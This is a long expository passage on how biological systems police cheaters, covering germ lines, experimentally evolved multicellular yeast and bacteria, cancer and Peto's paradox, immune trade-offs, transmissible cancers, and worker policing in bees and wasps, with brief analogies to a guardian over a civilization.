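The germ line consists of the cells that can give rise to eggs or sperm. Most animals set it apart early in development. After that, a mutation that arises in a skin cell cannot reach the offspring, however fast the cell multiplies. Only mutations that arise before the separation or in the germ line itself can be inherited. Early separation does not stop a mutant cell from multiplying within the body, which is how tumors arise.

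Complex bodies don't require early separation of reproductive cells, since plants usually form eggs and pollen late, from growing tips that also produce leaves and stems. Fisher and colleagues count animals, fungi, plants, red algae and brown algae as the five groups with complex bodies, and all five have a single-cell stage. Sterile cells may have evolved because specialization is efficient, with control of conflict as a side benefit. In some relatives of the green alga *Volvox*, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their whiplike flagella to keep the colony afloat. West and colleagues explain that selection favors this division of labor when a cell achieves more by concentrating on one task than by splitting its effort between two.

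Limits on division also remove opportunity inside the body. Many cells stop dividing when they specialize, and mammalian red blood cells even lose their nucleus. Most other human body cells lose a little DNA from the ends of their chromosomes each time they divide, and stop after tens of divisions. Ågren and colleagues add that mammalian cells control division through several overlapping mechanisms, so a single mutation is seldom enough for a cell to escape them.

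Programmed cell death is the closest of the four to punishment. A cell that has damaged DNA, or that has begun to multiply when it should not, can dismantle itself in an orderly way. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement, because the offender and the enforcer are the same cell. The cell gains nothing by dying, so a gene for this behavior can spread only if the surviving cells that benefit tend to carry it too. The body's harshest penalty therefore depends on its cells being close kin, descended from one cell. A civilization of unrelated individuals could not expect offenders to punish themselves in this way.

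Cells also kill themselves for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Dictyostelium* cells die to build the stalk, and West and colleagues mention bacteria that burst to release substances that reduce competition. Programmed death in a simple organism is therefore not evidence of past conflict among its cells.

### Groups that evolved in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers watch multicellular groups from the time they first form. National Geographic's *Evolving globs of yeast may unlock mysteries of multicellular life* recounts how the biologist William Ratcliff announced results in 2012 with "snowflake" yeast, a mutant whose daughter cells do not easily break away from their mothers. The cells form small branching clusters. When a cluster becomes crowded, branches snap off and grow into new clusters, so every cluster remains a clone without any cell needing to recognize or exclude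 outsiders.

Since 2018 Ratcliff's group at Georgia Tech has run a long-term experiment with this yeast. Each day the researchers let the clusters settle in liquid and keep those that sink fastest, which favors large ones. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj et al., 2023) covers the first 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. In all five populations that grew without oxygen, clusters went from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. Their cells grew longer and their branches became entangled, so clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as tough as wood and held together even when individual connections broke.

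Clusters this large might have formed by sticking together, which would have mixed unrelated cells. The team tested this by labeling one strain with either a red or a green marker and growing the two versions together for five rounds. All 70 clusters they examined were a single color.

By 2025 the experiment had reached 1,000 days. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) found that yeast with twice the original number of chromosomes had become dominant within 50 days in all ten populations it studied, five grown with oxygen and five without. Yeast usually loses extra chromosomes within a few hundred generations, but here the doubling persisted for nearly 5,000 because it produces larger, longer cells and therefore larger clusters. The team then grew 40 populations descended from the day-1,000 yeast for 70 days on solid plates,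 which favor small clusters, and 22 of them lost some or all of the extra DNA. Selection between clusters had been maintaining this property of the cells.

Size has also limited the clusters less than biologists expected. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) shows that the cells' metabolism sets the surrounding liquid in motion, and the flow brings in nutrients for cells deep inside a large cluster, which would otherwise be expected to run short of food. Clustering might even begin as a side effect. In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026), a snowflake strain outcompeted a single-celled one when both lacked a gene that helps control cell division, even though the procedure did not select for settling. These clusters evolved without any known policing, but they are still masses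 of similar cells, without an animal's specialized tissues.

A single-cell bottleneck can also evolve quickly. In *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle*, Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013) observed *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga, evolve a multicellular form in the laboratory, with each new group developing from one cell. The bottleneck may therefore have been present early in some lineages, before there was much conflict between cells for it to control.

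In the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, some mutants overproduce a glue that holds daughter cells together. In an unshaken vial, they form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Belonging to the mat has drawbacks for individual cells, but the benefits outweigh them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*. New mutants then appear that cheat by no longer making the glue. They grow faster and weaken the mat, which may eventually sink.

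A mat of glued cells has no obvious way to reproduce, but cells that make no glue, called cheaters, can leave it. In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and colleagues used cheaters to build a life cycle. In one treatment, each mat had to produce cheaters, which the researchers moved to a fresh vial. There the cheaters had to give rise to glue-making cells, which founded the next mat. In the other treatment, the researchers removed the cheaters and started new mats directly from glue-making cells. When a line died out, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving line.

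The mats that reproduced through cheaters became better at leaving new mats while their cells became worse competitors. This did not happen in the other treatment. One line that reproduced through cheaters evolved a genetic switch that made cells change between the two types much more often. The cheaters had become something like a germ line, which suggests that a group can sometimes use its cheaters instead of suppressing them. But this happened because mats competed with other mats, and in a single mat with no others to replace it, the same cheaters would have been destructive.

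### Did policing come first or later?

These cases suggest that shared interest usually came first and that policing dealt with the conflicts that remained. West and colleagues hold a similar view, as does Bourke for bodies. Small clonal groups can do without policing, but large bodies need it because their growth takes many more cell divisions, each of which could produce a cheater. At a hypothetical rate of one cheater per million divisions, about one in 10,000 clusters of 100 cells would contain a cheater, compared with more than a third of clusters of 450,000 cells. About 30 million cheater mutations would arise in the growth of a human body.

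Policing can also evolve in groups that form by aggregation. The *Myxococcus* cheater that took a quarter of the spores lost its large advantage when mixed with strains carrying a mutation in the gene *rpoB*. Infection Control Today describes another study, in which *Myxococcus* evolved behavior that eliminated the advantage of cheating. In *Dictyostelium*, some cheating mutations also damage other cell functions, which may keep them from spreading. Yet both microbes can still live as single cells. A guardian over a world of strangers would also have to begin with policing. The microbes show that cooperation can persist under policing, but no aggregating lineage in Fisher and colleagues' survey has become a new individual.

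Other biologists give conflict a larger role from the start. In his 1987 book *The Evolution of Individuality*, Leo Buss argued that much of animal development, including the early separation of the germ line, arose from competition among cell lineages, some of which shut others out of reproduction. Richard Michod later modeled early groups of cells in which mutation kept producing uncooperative members. He found that genes for a separate germ line or for policing could spread because they reduced this conflict, and he treated their spread as part of what makes a group an individual.

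Ågren and colleagues modeled early stages of cooperation to challenge the idea that enforcement matters only for maintaining it. In their model of a simple multicellular body, cells can turn cancerous by mutation, and a cell can devote resources to suppressing the effects of such mutations, for example by killing itself. They varied the mutation rate from one in a trillion to one in a thousand and found that this self-enforcement evolves under some conditions. It evolves only because the cell's clone-mates benefit, so the model assumes the shared interest that West and colleagues place first. The model does show that policing could have evolved very soon after that shared interest arose, once mutants were common enough for the benefits of policing to outweigh the resources it used. It is hard to tell from living species how soon that was, because effective policing leaves few cheaters for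 biologists to find.

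## Cancer and the limits of policing in bodies

New mutations soon make some of the cells in a body different from the rest. If a mutation makes a cell and its descendants divide faster, or survive when they should die, those cells become more common. This is natural selection within the body, and cancer is its most harmful result. Selection within the body favors whichever cells are multiplying fastest now, even though a tumor that kills its host usually dies too.

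Cancer usually takes several mutations, and each one that lets a cell multiply makes it more likely that one of its descendants will acquire the next. Suppose cancer took two mutations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of arising in any given cell. The chance that a particular cell acquires both is one in a trillion. But if the first mutation lets the cell multiply into a million cells, on average one of them will acquire the second.

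Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as cheating on the rules that hold a body together. Normal cells limit their division, die when they should, divide labor, share resources and maintain the material around them. Cancer cells can break all of these rules. They keep dividing, fail to specialize, and release signals that make blood vessels grow toward them. They also produce enzymes that break down the mesh of proteins between cells, which lets them invade other tissues.

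Complex multicellular life evolved at least seven times. Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer in each branch and found reports of disorganized or unspecialized growth in animals, fungi, plants and algae. In one survey in the Philippines, 39 percent of massive *Porites* corals had tumors. Some mutant fungi form mounds ten times the size of a normal fruiting body. Tumors that spread to distant parts of the body occur almost only in animals, whose blood can carry loose cells. Rigid walls hold plant cells in place. Animals also seem more prone to cancer of any kind, but biologists have searched for it much harder in animals than in other organisms.

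### How tumors get past the defenses

Cells correct most copying errors in their DNA and repair most damage before it becomes a permanent mutation. A cell that loses part of this machinery mutates faster. Most of the extra mutations do nothing or harm the cell, but they also make it more likely to acquire one that helps it multiply. People with Lynch syndrome inherit one faulty copy of a gene for correcting copying errors. Their cells have to lose only the other copy to lose the gene's function, and their risk of bowel cancer is several times higher than usual.

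If damage remains, a protein called p53 can stop the cell from dividing or make it destroy itself. Roughly half of human cancers have mutations in *TP53*, the gene for this protein. Other tumors disable the protein but leave the gene intact. Aktipis and colleagues describe a leukemia-like cancer of clams and other shellfish in which the cells trap p53 outside the nucleus, where it cannot act on the genes it normally controls. Most human cancers also switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes and so removes the usual limit on how many times a cell can divide.

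Tissue structure restricts what a mutant cell can gain. The lining of the intestine consists of millions of pits called crypts, each with a few stem cells at the bottom. Their daughter cells move upward, specialize, and fall off within days, taking any new mutations with them. A mutant stem cell can take over its own crypt but has difficulty spreading beyond it unless the crypt splits in two. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that dividing the lining into crypts turns one unmanageable policing problem into many small ones. Most bowel cancers have mutations in a gene called *APC* that keep cells dividing when they should be specializing, so they pile up into a growth instead of falling off.

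The immune system attacks some of the cells that escape these controls. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and white blood cells called T cells kill cells that display abnormal fragments. Engels and colleagues reported in 2011 that transplant recipients in the United States, who take drugs that suppress this response, developed cancer about twice as often as the general population. But immune attack also selects for tumor cells that evade it. Some stop displaying fragments, and others carry a surface protein that switches T cells off. Inflammation, part of the normal immune response, can also help a tumor grow.

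### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Mutant cells also thrive in tissue that shows no sign of disease. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 tiny samples of eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73 who had undergone surgery for drooping eyelids. Between 18 and 32 percent of the cells had driver mutations, which help a cell outgrow its neighbors and can contribute to cancer. The skin had about 140 of these mutations per square centimeter, yet it looked and functioned normally.

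Sunlight had caused most of the mutations in skin, so skin might have been a special case. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) covers 844 esophagus samples from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. In middle age, esophagus cells had about a tenth as many mutations as cells in sun-exposed skin, but the density of driver mutations was higher. The most common driver mutations were in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps direct cells toward specializing instead of dividing. Cells with *NOTCH1* mutations covered 1 to 6 percent of the lining in the three donors under 40, and roughly 30 to 80 percent in five of the six older donors.

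Some large clones may simply be old. *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution* (Schenck, Kim and colleagues, 2022) models skin in which many mutations are widespread because they arose early in life, without giving the cell any advantage. This is unlikely to explain the spread of *NOTCH1* mutations. In the esophagus, more than 98 percent of the 2,055 mutations found in the coding part of that gene changed the protein, more than chance would produce.

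These clones show that a cell can outcompete its neighbors without being especially dangerous to the body. Only about 10 percent of cancers of the same tissue type have *NOTCH1* mutations, far fewer than expected if such cells were the usual source of tumors. By contrast, *TP53* is mutated in 5 to 10 percent of the normal lining on average but in more than 90 percent of the cancers. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023) reports that in mice, *Notch1* mutations help clones spread but impair tumor growth. Colom and colleagues (2021) found that in mice given a carcinogen, many early esophageal tumors disappeared because mutant clones in the surrounding tissue displaced them.

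A body can therefore function for decades with cheater cells in much of its tissue, and some of these cells hold back more dangerous ones. It only has to prevent the rare combinations of mutations that would kill it, not eliminate every cheater.

### Peto's paradox

Animals with more cells and longer lives should get more cancer. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives more than 30 times as long. If every cell had the same risk per year, a human would have 30,000 times the lifetime risk of a mouse. If one mouse in 100 developed a cancer, the average human would develop 300 cancers.

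The predicted gap is even wider if cancer needs several mutations. The chance that a cell has acquired three particular mutations rises roughly with the cube of time, so the ratio becomes 1,000 × 30³, or 27 million. Yet the two species have broadly similar risks. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed this out in 1977, and biologists call it Peto's paradox. Within a species, cancer risk does rise with size. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones.

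Part of the answer is that cells in long-lived animals mutate more slowly. In *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022) sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 species. The rate ranged from 47 mutations a year in humans to 796 in mice. A human cell would have about 3,900 mutations after 84 years. The total at the end of life differed only about threefold across species, although lifespans differed 30-fold. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cautions that this pattern may not apply to every tissue, since human blood stem cells accumulate many more mutations over a lifetime than those of mice.

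Slower mutation would offset most of the added cancer risk from a longer life, but not the risk from having 1,000 times as many cells. Cagan and colleagues found that mutation rates depend on lifespan and, after accounting for lifespan, hardly at all on size. Giraffes and naked mole-rats both live for about 25 years and acquire 99 and 93 mutations a year, even though a giraffe weighs about 23,000 times as much. Large animals therefore probably have other defenses against cancer.

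Elephants may be an example. They have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans have two, one from each parent. In 2015 Abegglen and colleagues exposed white blood cells to radiation and counted how many destroyed themselves. About 15 percent of the elephant cells did, compared with 7 percent of cells from healthy people and 3 percent of cells from people who had inherited a faulty copy of *TP53*.

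### Do larger animals get more cancer?

*Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) tested the paradox with zoo records for 110,148 adult mammals of 191 species, including postmortem results for 11,840 of the animals. Neither body mass nor life expectancy had a significant effect on the risk of dying from cancer. For a given life expectancy, the paper's model predicts that cancer kills 3.8 percent of animals in a species weighing 1 kilogram and 2.9 percent in one weighing about a ton. Diet mattered more, and the risk was highest in mammals that often eat other mammals.

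Two later studies did find an effect of size. Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, analyzed 16,049 necropsies (animal autopsies) from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. They counted all tumors, including benign ones and those that hadn't killed the animal. According to AACR's *Why Elephants Don't Get Cancer but Ferrets Do*, the share of animals with any tumor rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass. In the 2025 journal version, malignant tumors were more common in larger species only when the analysis controlled for gestation time, because species with long pregnancies tend to be larger but have less cancer.

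Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, used the same records for 263 species but analyzed the number of tumors instead of converting it to a percentage for each species. They found that larger species had more malignant tumors in all four groups of animals and concluded that the paradox is false. But the increase is small. The slope they report for birds and mammals implies that an animal 1,000 times heavier than another has about 2.4 times as many malignant tumors, whereas equal risk per cell would imply 1,000 times as many.

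For that reason, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, rejected the conclusion. They argued that Peto had said size makes far less difference than cell numbers predict, not that it makes none. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, made the same point. Compton's own team had described its results as "contrary to Peto's paradox", so the dispute is partly about what the name means. Both sides accept that large animals have evolved better defenses. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, add that the usual statistical methods in this field often fail to account for uncertainty in the data.

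Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose lineages had changed size rapidly had less cancer than others of the same size. They estimate that rapid size change is associated with a 56 percent reduction in malignant tumors in the Asian elephant, and they interpret the overall finding as evidence that defenses against cancer evolved along with size. Compton and colleagues object that the measure of size change counts shrinking as well as growth, and that a lineage that grew quickly might have had too little time to evolve better defenses.

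Elephants may also be less resistant to cancer than their reputation suggests. In two of the studies Compton and colleagues cite, about 41 percent of Asian elephants had a tumor, which puts the species among the ten with the highest rates in their records. Most of these tumors were benign, but estimates of the share of elephants with malignant tumors range from 0.4 to 14.6 percent. When Compton's team tested cells from 15 species, those with a stronger response to DNA damage tended to come from species with fewer tumors, but the trend was not statistically significant. Extra copies of *TP53* are a plausible defense, but how much cancer they prevent is still uncertain.

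If larger bodies do have better policing, it evolved because individuals with weaker defenses died or left fewer offspring over many generations, not simply because bodies became larger. A civilization without rivals would have to replace this selection with deliberate design.

### Why selection has not removed cancer

A defense against cancer can spread only if it adds more offspring than it takes away. In a hypothetical population of mice, a cancer strikes in old age, and only one mouse in 50 lives long enough to get it. A mouse saved from it would go on to have half as many offspring as an average mouse has in its lifetime, so a gene that prevented the cancer completely would raise average reproduction by 1 percent. If the same gene also made every litter 2 percent smaller, selection would remove it.

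Selection therefore tends to weaken with age, because fewer animals are still alive and the survivors have less reproduction ahead of them. Cagan and colleagues note that it is too weak to delay aging far beyond the age at which a species' members typically die in the wild. Weaker selection in old age cannot account for every cancer, since in most of the species that Compton's team studied, the large majority of animals with tumors died before reaching their species' average lifespan. But zoos protect animals from hunger and predators, so some of these animals might have died even sooner in the wild.

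A stronger defense against cancer can harm the body in other ways. In 2002 Tyner, Donehower and colleagues described mice with a mutation that made p53 more active. About 6 percent of these mice developed tumors, compared with more than 45 percent of normal mice. But their bones became thin, their organs shrank, and their wounds healed slowly. Half of them had died by 96 weeks, compared with 118 weeks for normal mice. This was probably because p53 killed cells that the tissues needed for repair or stopped them from dividing.

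The mutation had also removed some neighboring genes, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the same year, García-Cao and colleagues reported on mice with extra copies of *TP53* that remained under normal control, so p53 became active only when a cell was damaged or stressed. These mice had fewer tumors and aged normally. The harm in the first experiment may therefore have come from p53 acting when no cell needed to be stopped. This suggests that the timing of policing matters at least as much as its strength, and that policing needs reliable information about which cells are dangerous.

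### When the immune system attacks the body

The immune system faces the same difficulty, since a T cell that can destroy a tumor can also destroy healthy tissue. The body makes T cells with randomly varied receptors so that they can recognize new threats. Inevitably, some of these receptors match the body's own proteins. Most T cells that react strongly to those proteins die in the thymus, an organ in the chest, before they enter the blood. Some escape, and regulatory T cells suppress them.

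Autoimmune disease results when these restraints fail. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the cells that make insulin, and in multiple sclerosis the immune system damages the insulation around nerves. Conrad and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about one person in ten in the United Kingdom has an autoimmune disease. Children born without working regulatory T cells usually become severely ill within months, and many die young unless they receive a transplant of blood-forming cells.

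Cancer treatment has made the trade-off measurable. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block the signals that restrain T cells. In 2015, Larkin and colleagues reported on a trial of two of these drugs, ipilimumab and nivolumab, in 945 patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer.

| Treatment | Patients whose tumors shrank substantially | Patients with severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 19% | 27% |
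| Nivolumab | 44% | 16% |
| Both drugs | 58% | 55% |

Many of the side effects came from immune attacks on healthy organs such as the bowel and liver. Nivolumab worked better than ipilimumab and did less harm, so more effective policing does not always do more damage. But adding ipilimumab to nivolumab helped another 14 percent of patients while more than tripling the rate of severe side effects. A guardian with the power to stop any dangerous agent would also make mistakes like the attacks on healthy organs, and the body manages these only by having separate cells that restrain the immune cells that attack.

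### Cancers that outlive their hosts

In a few species, cancer cells have spread from one animal to another and outlived the animal in which they arose. The best known are the facial tumors of Tasmanian devils, first noticed in 1996. Devils bite each other's faces when they fight and mate, and the bites transfer living tumor cells. These cells all descend from those of a single female that probably lived in the 1980s. They display very few of the surface proteins that would normally mark them as foreign, so the next devil's immune system usually fails to reject them. Devil numbers have fallen by around 80 percent where the disease has been present longest. In 2014 researchers found a second transmissible cancer in the species, which had started independently in a male.

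A cancer that dogs pass on during mating is much older. It began in a single dog several thousand years ago and now occurs across most of the world. Its cells have replaced their mitochondria with ones from their hosts at least five times, possibly because the originals had accumulated harmful mutations. The tumor often shrinks after some months as the dog's immune system begins to recognize it, but by then it may have spread to another dog.

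The leukemia-like disease of clams is also transmissible. Aktipis and colleagues described the origin of the cancer cells as unclear. But in 2015 Metzger and colleagues compared DNA from soft-shell clams along the coast of North America and found that the cancer cells matched each other and not their hosts. The cells therefore belonged to one lineage that had spread between animals, probably through seawater. In some populations the disease affects up to 95 percent of clams in autumn.

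These cancers have become parasites. Selection on them no longer stops when a host dies, and it favors cells that spread well to new hosts as well as multiply within one. Hosts can evolve in response. Epstein and colleagues found in 2016 that genes in two regions of the devil's genome had changed in frequency within four to six generations of the disease's arrival, and some devils have since recovered from their tumors.

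Transmissible cancers are rare because the cells must reach another body and then survive its immune system, which normally rejects foreign tissue. Nearly every other tumor dies with the body it arose in. Children may inherit a gene that makes cancer more likely, but not the tumor itself. Bodies whose defenses hold continue to reproduce, so a species can lose many members to cancer and still persist.

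## Worker policing in insect colonies

A honeybee colony has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, nearly all of them her daughters. Workers cannot mate, but they have functional ovaries. In bees, wasps and ants, fertilized eggs normally develop into females and unfertilized eggs into males, so a worker can have sons without mating. Very few do, because other workers find and eat their eggs. Biologists call this worker policing. Unlike the controls inside a body, it takes place between separate animals, and honeybee workers are much less closely related to each other than a body's cells are.

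### Why a worker removes another worker's egg

A worker's genetic interest in a male depends on the share of her genes that he is likely to carry. A worker passes half of her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Half of her genes came from the queen, and each of those has an even chance of being in any given son of the queen, so her relatedness to a brother is 0.25.

Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. A male has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Two workers with the same father share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from the queen, which makes their relatedness 0.75. Workers with different fathers share only 0.25. Each worker passes half of her genes to a son, so a full sister's son is related by 0.375 and a half sister's son by 0.125. If the queen mated equally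 with *k* males, another worker is a full sister with probability 1/*k*, and the average relatedness to her son is

0.375/*k* + 0.125(1 − 1/*k*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*k*

| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

When a queen has mated with more than two males, a worker gains if the colony raises a son of the queen instead of another worker's son. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, according to Ratnieks and Visscher. Each worker would still do best by raising a son of her own, but nearly all the other workers lose if she does. This resembles the parliament of genes, in which most of the genome loses when one gene spreads at the expense of the rest.

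How many workers would lay eggs if nobody removed them? Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, worked this out from Hamilton's rule. A worker that lays eggs gets a share of the colony's males but stops working, so the colony raises fewer young. The more workers already lay, the smaller the share that one more can get, and the number of layers settles where the gain equals the loss. In a large colony where most males are workers' sons, the proportion of layers settles at

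(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14 percent when the queen has mated once, 33 percent when she has mated twice, and 54 percent when she has mated with ten males. Yet when researchers dissected 10,634 honeybee workers from colonies with a queen, only 0.07 percent had active ovaries. Kinship would lead many workers to help even without policing, but it can't explain why almost all of them do.

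### What happens to the eggs

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the policing idea in 1989 by comparing how long male eggs laid by workers and by queens survived in honeybee colonies. After 24 hours, 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 percent) remained, compared with 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7 percent), according to Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006). More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, perhaps because handling had disturbed them, so the most useful figure is the ratio of the survival rates, which was about 67 to 1 in favor of queen-laid eggs.

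Counts of males in ordinary colonies fit this result. Workers lay about 7 percent of the male eggs, but in one sample only 37 of 28,980 adult males, or 0.13 percent, were workers' sons.

Honeybee workers police mostly by destroying other workers' eggs, not by punishing the layers. Over many generations, this selects against laying, because workers that try it waste effort and leave few sons. Some ants punish the offender directly. In certain species, nestmates attack a laying worker, which makes her ovaries shrink. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers seize a challenger to the breeding female and hold her down with her legs spread, which ends the challenge.

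Pirk and colleagues proposed in 2004 that honeybee workers are simply cleaning out eggs that would not hatch. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this because workers leave dead queen-laid eggs in place, and because colonies that have lost their queen raise large numbers of workers' sons.

Policing also requires workers to tell worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, and at least some ants partly learn to do so. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes groups of workers that lived without a queen for nine weeks. At the start, no more than 4 percent of worker-laid eggs survived a day with these workers. By the end, policing had weakened most in groups that had become used to worker-laid eggs, where 77 percent survived, compared with 24 percent in groups that had lived with queen-laid eggs and 18 percent in groups that had lived with no eggs.

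### Better policing, fewer offenders

If policing keeps workers from laying eggs, fewer workers should lay in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker-laid egg was to survive than a queen-laid one, so 100 percent means that no worker-laid eggs survived.

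| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
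| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, more effective policing went with fewer laying workers (a very strong correlation, −0.94). Kinship also promotes restraint. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, species with closer kinship had fewer laying workers. In colonies with a queen they had more, because species with less related workers tend to have more effective policing, which hides the effect of kinship. Frank's model likewise predicts that policing spreads more easily where relatedness is low.

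The comparison covers only ten species, nine of them wasps from one family. Losing the queen also changes more than policing, because she and her brood give off chemical signals that discourage workers from developing their ovaries. The end of policing therefore cannot by itself account for the jump from 0.07 to 36 percent in honeybees. Still, the increase was largest in species with highly effective policing and absent in the two species in the table with the least effective policing.

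Honeybee workers also control food to stop larvae from cheating by developing into queens. A female larva would usually pass on more of her genes as a queen than as a worker. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56 percent of female honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01 percent do, because workers raise queens only in special large cells and give other larvae too little food. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so workers cannot control larval development this way. Up to 20 percent of females become queens, as theory predicts for colonies whose queen mates once, and workers soon kill the surplus. Ågren and colleagues suggest that the size difference between queens and workers in other species may have evolved partly as a form of enforcement.

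The queen does not direct any of this in a honeybee colony. In many other species, queens do eat workers' eggs, especially where colonies are small and one individual can watch over more of the nest. But policing that depends on one individual ends if she is killed, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother and then lay eggs without interference. The nearest thing to a guardian among social insects therefore works best in small groups, and those it polices can sometimes remove it.

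### Relatedness or efficiency?

Worker policing might have evolved because workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. It might also have evolved because a colony with many laying workers works badly. Laying workers spend time fighting and producing eggs instead of gathering food. They may lay more male eggs than the colony can raise, or replace the queen's female eggs with their own.

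This harm to the colony could favor policing even where relatedness alone would not. Suppose a colony raises equal numbers of new queens and males, and its own queen mated once. A worker's average relatedness to these young is 0.5 if the males are the queen's sons and about 0.56 if they are other workers' sons. Selection would favor policing if unrestrained worker laying reduced the colony's output by more than about 11 percent. If the queen had mated with ten males, the averages would be about 0.28 and 0.23, and selection would favor policing even if worker laying did no harm.

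Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested the relatedness explanation with genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. They found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so the relatedness explanation predicts that workers should produce the males. Yet in 30 of those 43 species, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. In the European hornet, for example, queens usually mate once, but workers still police. Hammond and Keller also suspected that biologists had found policing mainly in species with multiple mating because those were the species they had checked.

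Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply with a larger dataset of 90 species. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 percent of males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14 percent where the reverse was true. Worker policing was also more common in the first group. In the Saxon wasp, one study found worker policing only in colonies whose queen had mated with several males. However, Hammond and Keller point to four ant species in which differences between colonies do not fit the relatedness explanation.

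Relatedness seems to affect how common policing is, but the average of 14 percent is much lower than relatedness alone would predict. Both sides accept that other benefits matter. In some species, for example, the workers that eat others' eggs also lay their own, so their policing may simply remove competitors.

The efficiency explanation is more encouraging for a civilization of strangers because it does not depend on differences in kinship. But it still assumes that the workers are related to the young they raise, since a more productive colony benefits them genetically by raising more of their relatives. Strangers who did the policing would need some other benefit from the group's success.

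### Kinship came before policing

The ancestors of honeybees lived in much more closely related families, although today's honeybees make it look as though policing can hold a society together without close kinship. In 2008 Hughes and colleagues compiled mating records for 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants and used an evolutionary tree to infer how their ancestors had mated. The species covered eight independent origins of eusociality, in which some individuals specialize in reproduction and others in helping. In all eight, the ancestral females had each mated with a single male.

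Boomsma had proposed the monogamy hypothesis to explain this. If a mother mates with only one male, her daughter's relatedness to her siblings averages 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. Selection then favors helping her mother if this adds even slightly more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. If the mother has mated with two males, the average falls to 0.375, and a helper has to add more than 1.33 siblings. With ten males, she has to add more than 1.8.

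Hughes and colleagues also found that high levels of multiple mating occur only in lineages whose workers have lost the ability to mate and take over as full queens. By the time relatedness fell, workers could no longer return to living independently. Policing in honeybees has a relatedness advantage only when the queen has more than two mates, so that advantage must have arisen after the worker caste did. Policing for efficiency could have come earlier.

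Critics have questioned how much the 2008 result proves. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that if most ancestral species mated once, it's no surprise that the ancestors of the social species did too. Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports a similar objection from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said that the comparison left out many lineages that never became eusocial and that multiple mating could have evolved for reasons unrelated to kinship. These are fair criticisms of the claim that monogamy caused eusociality, but they weaken the claim about timing less, since high levels of multiple mating evolved several times, always in lineages that already had specialized workers.

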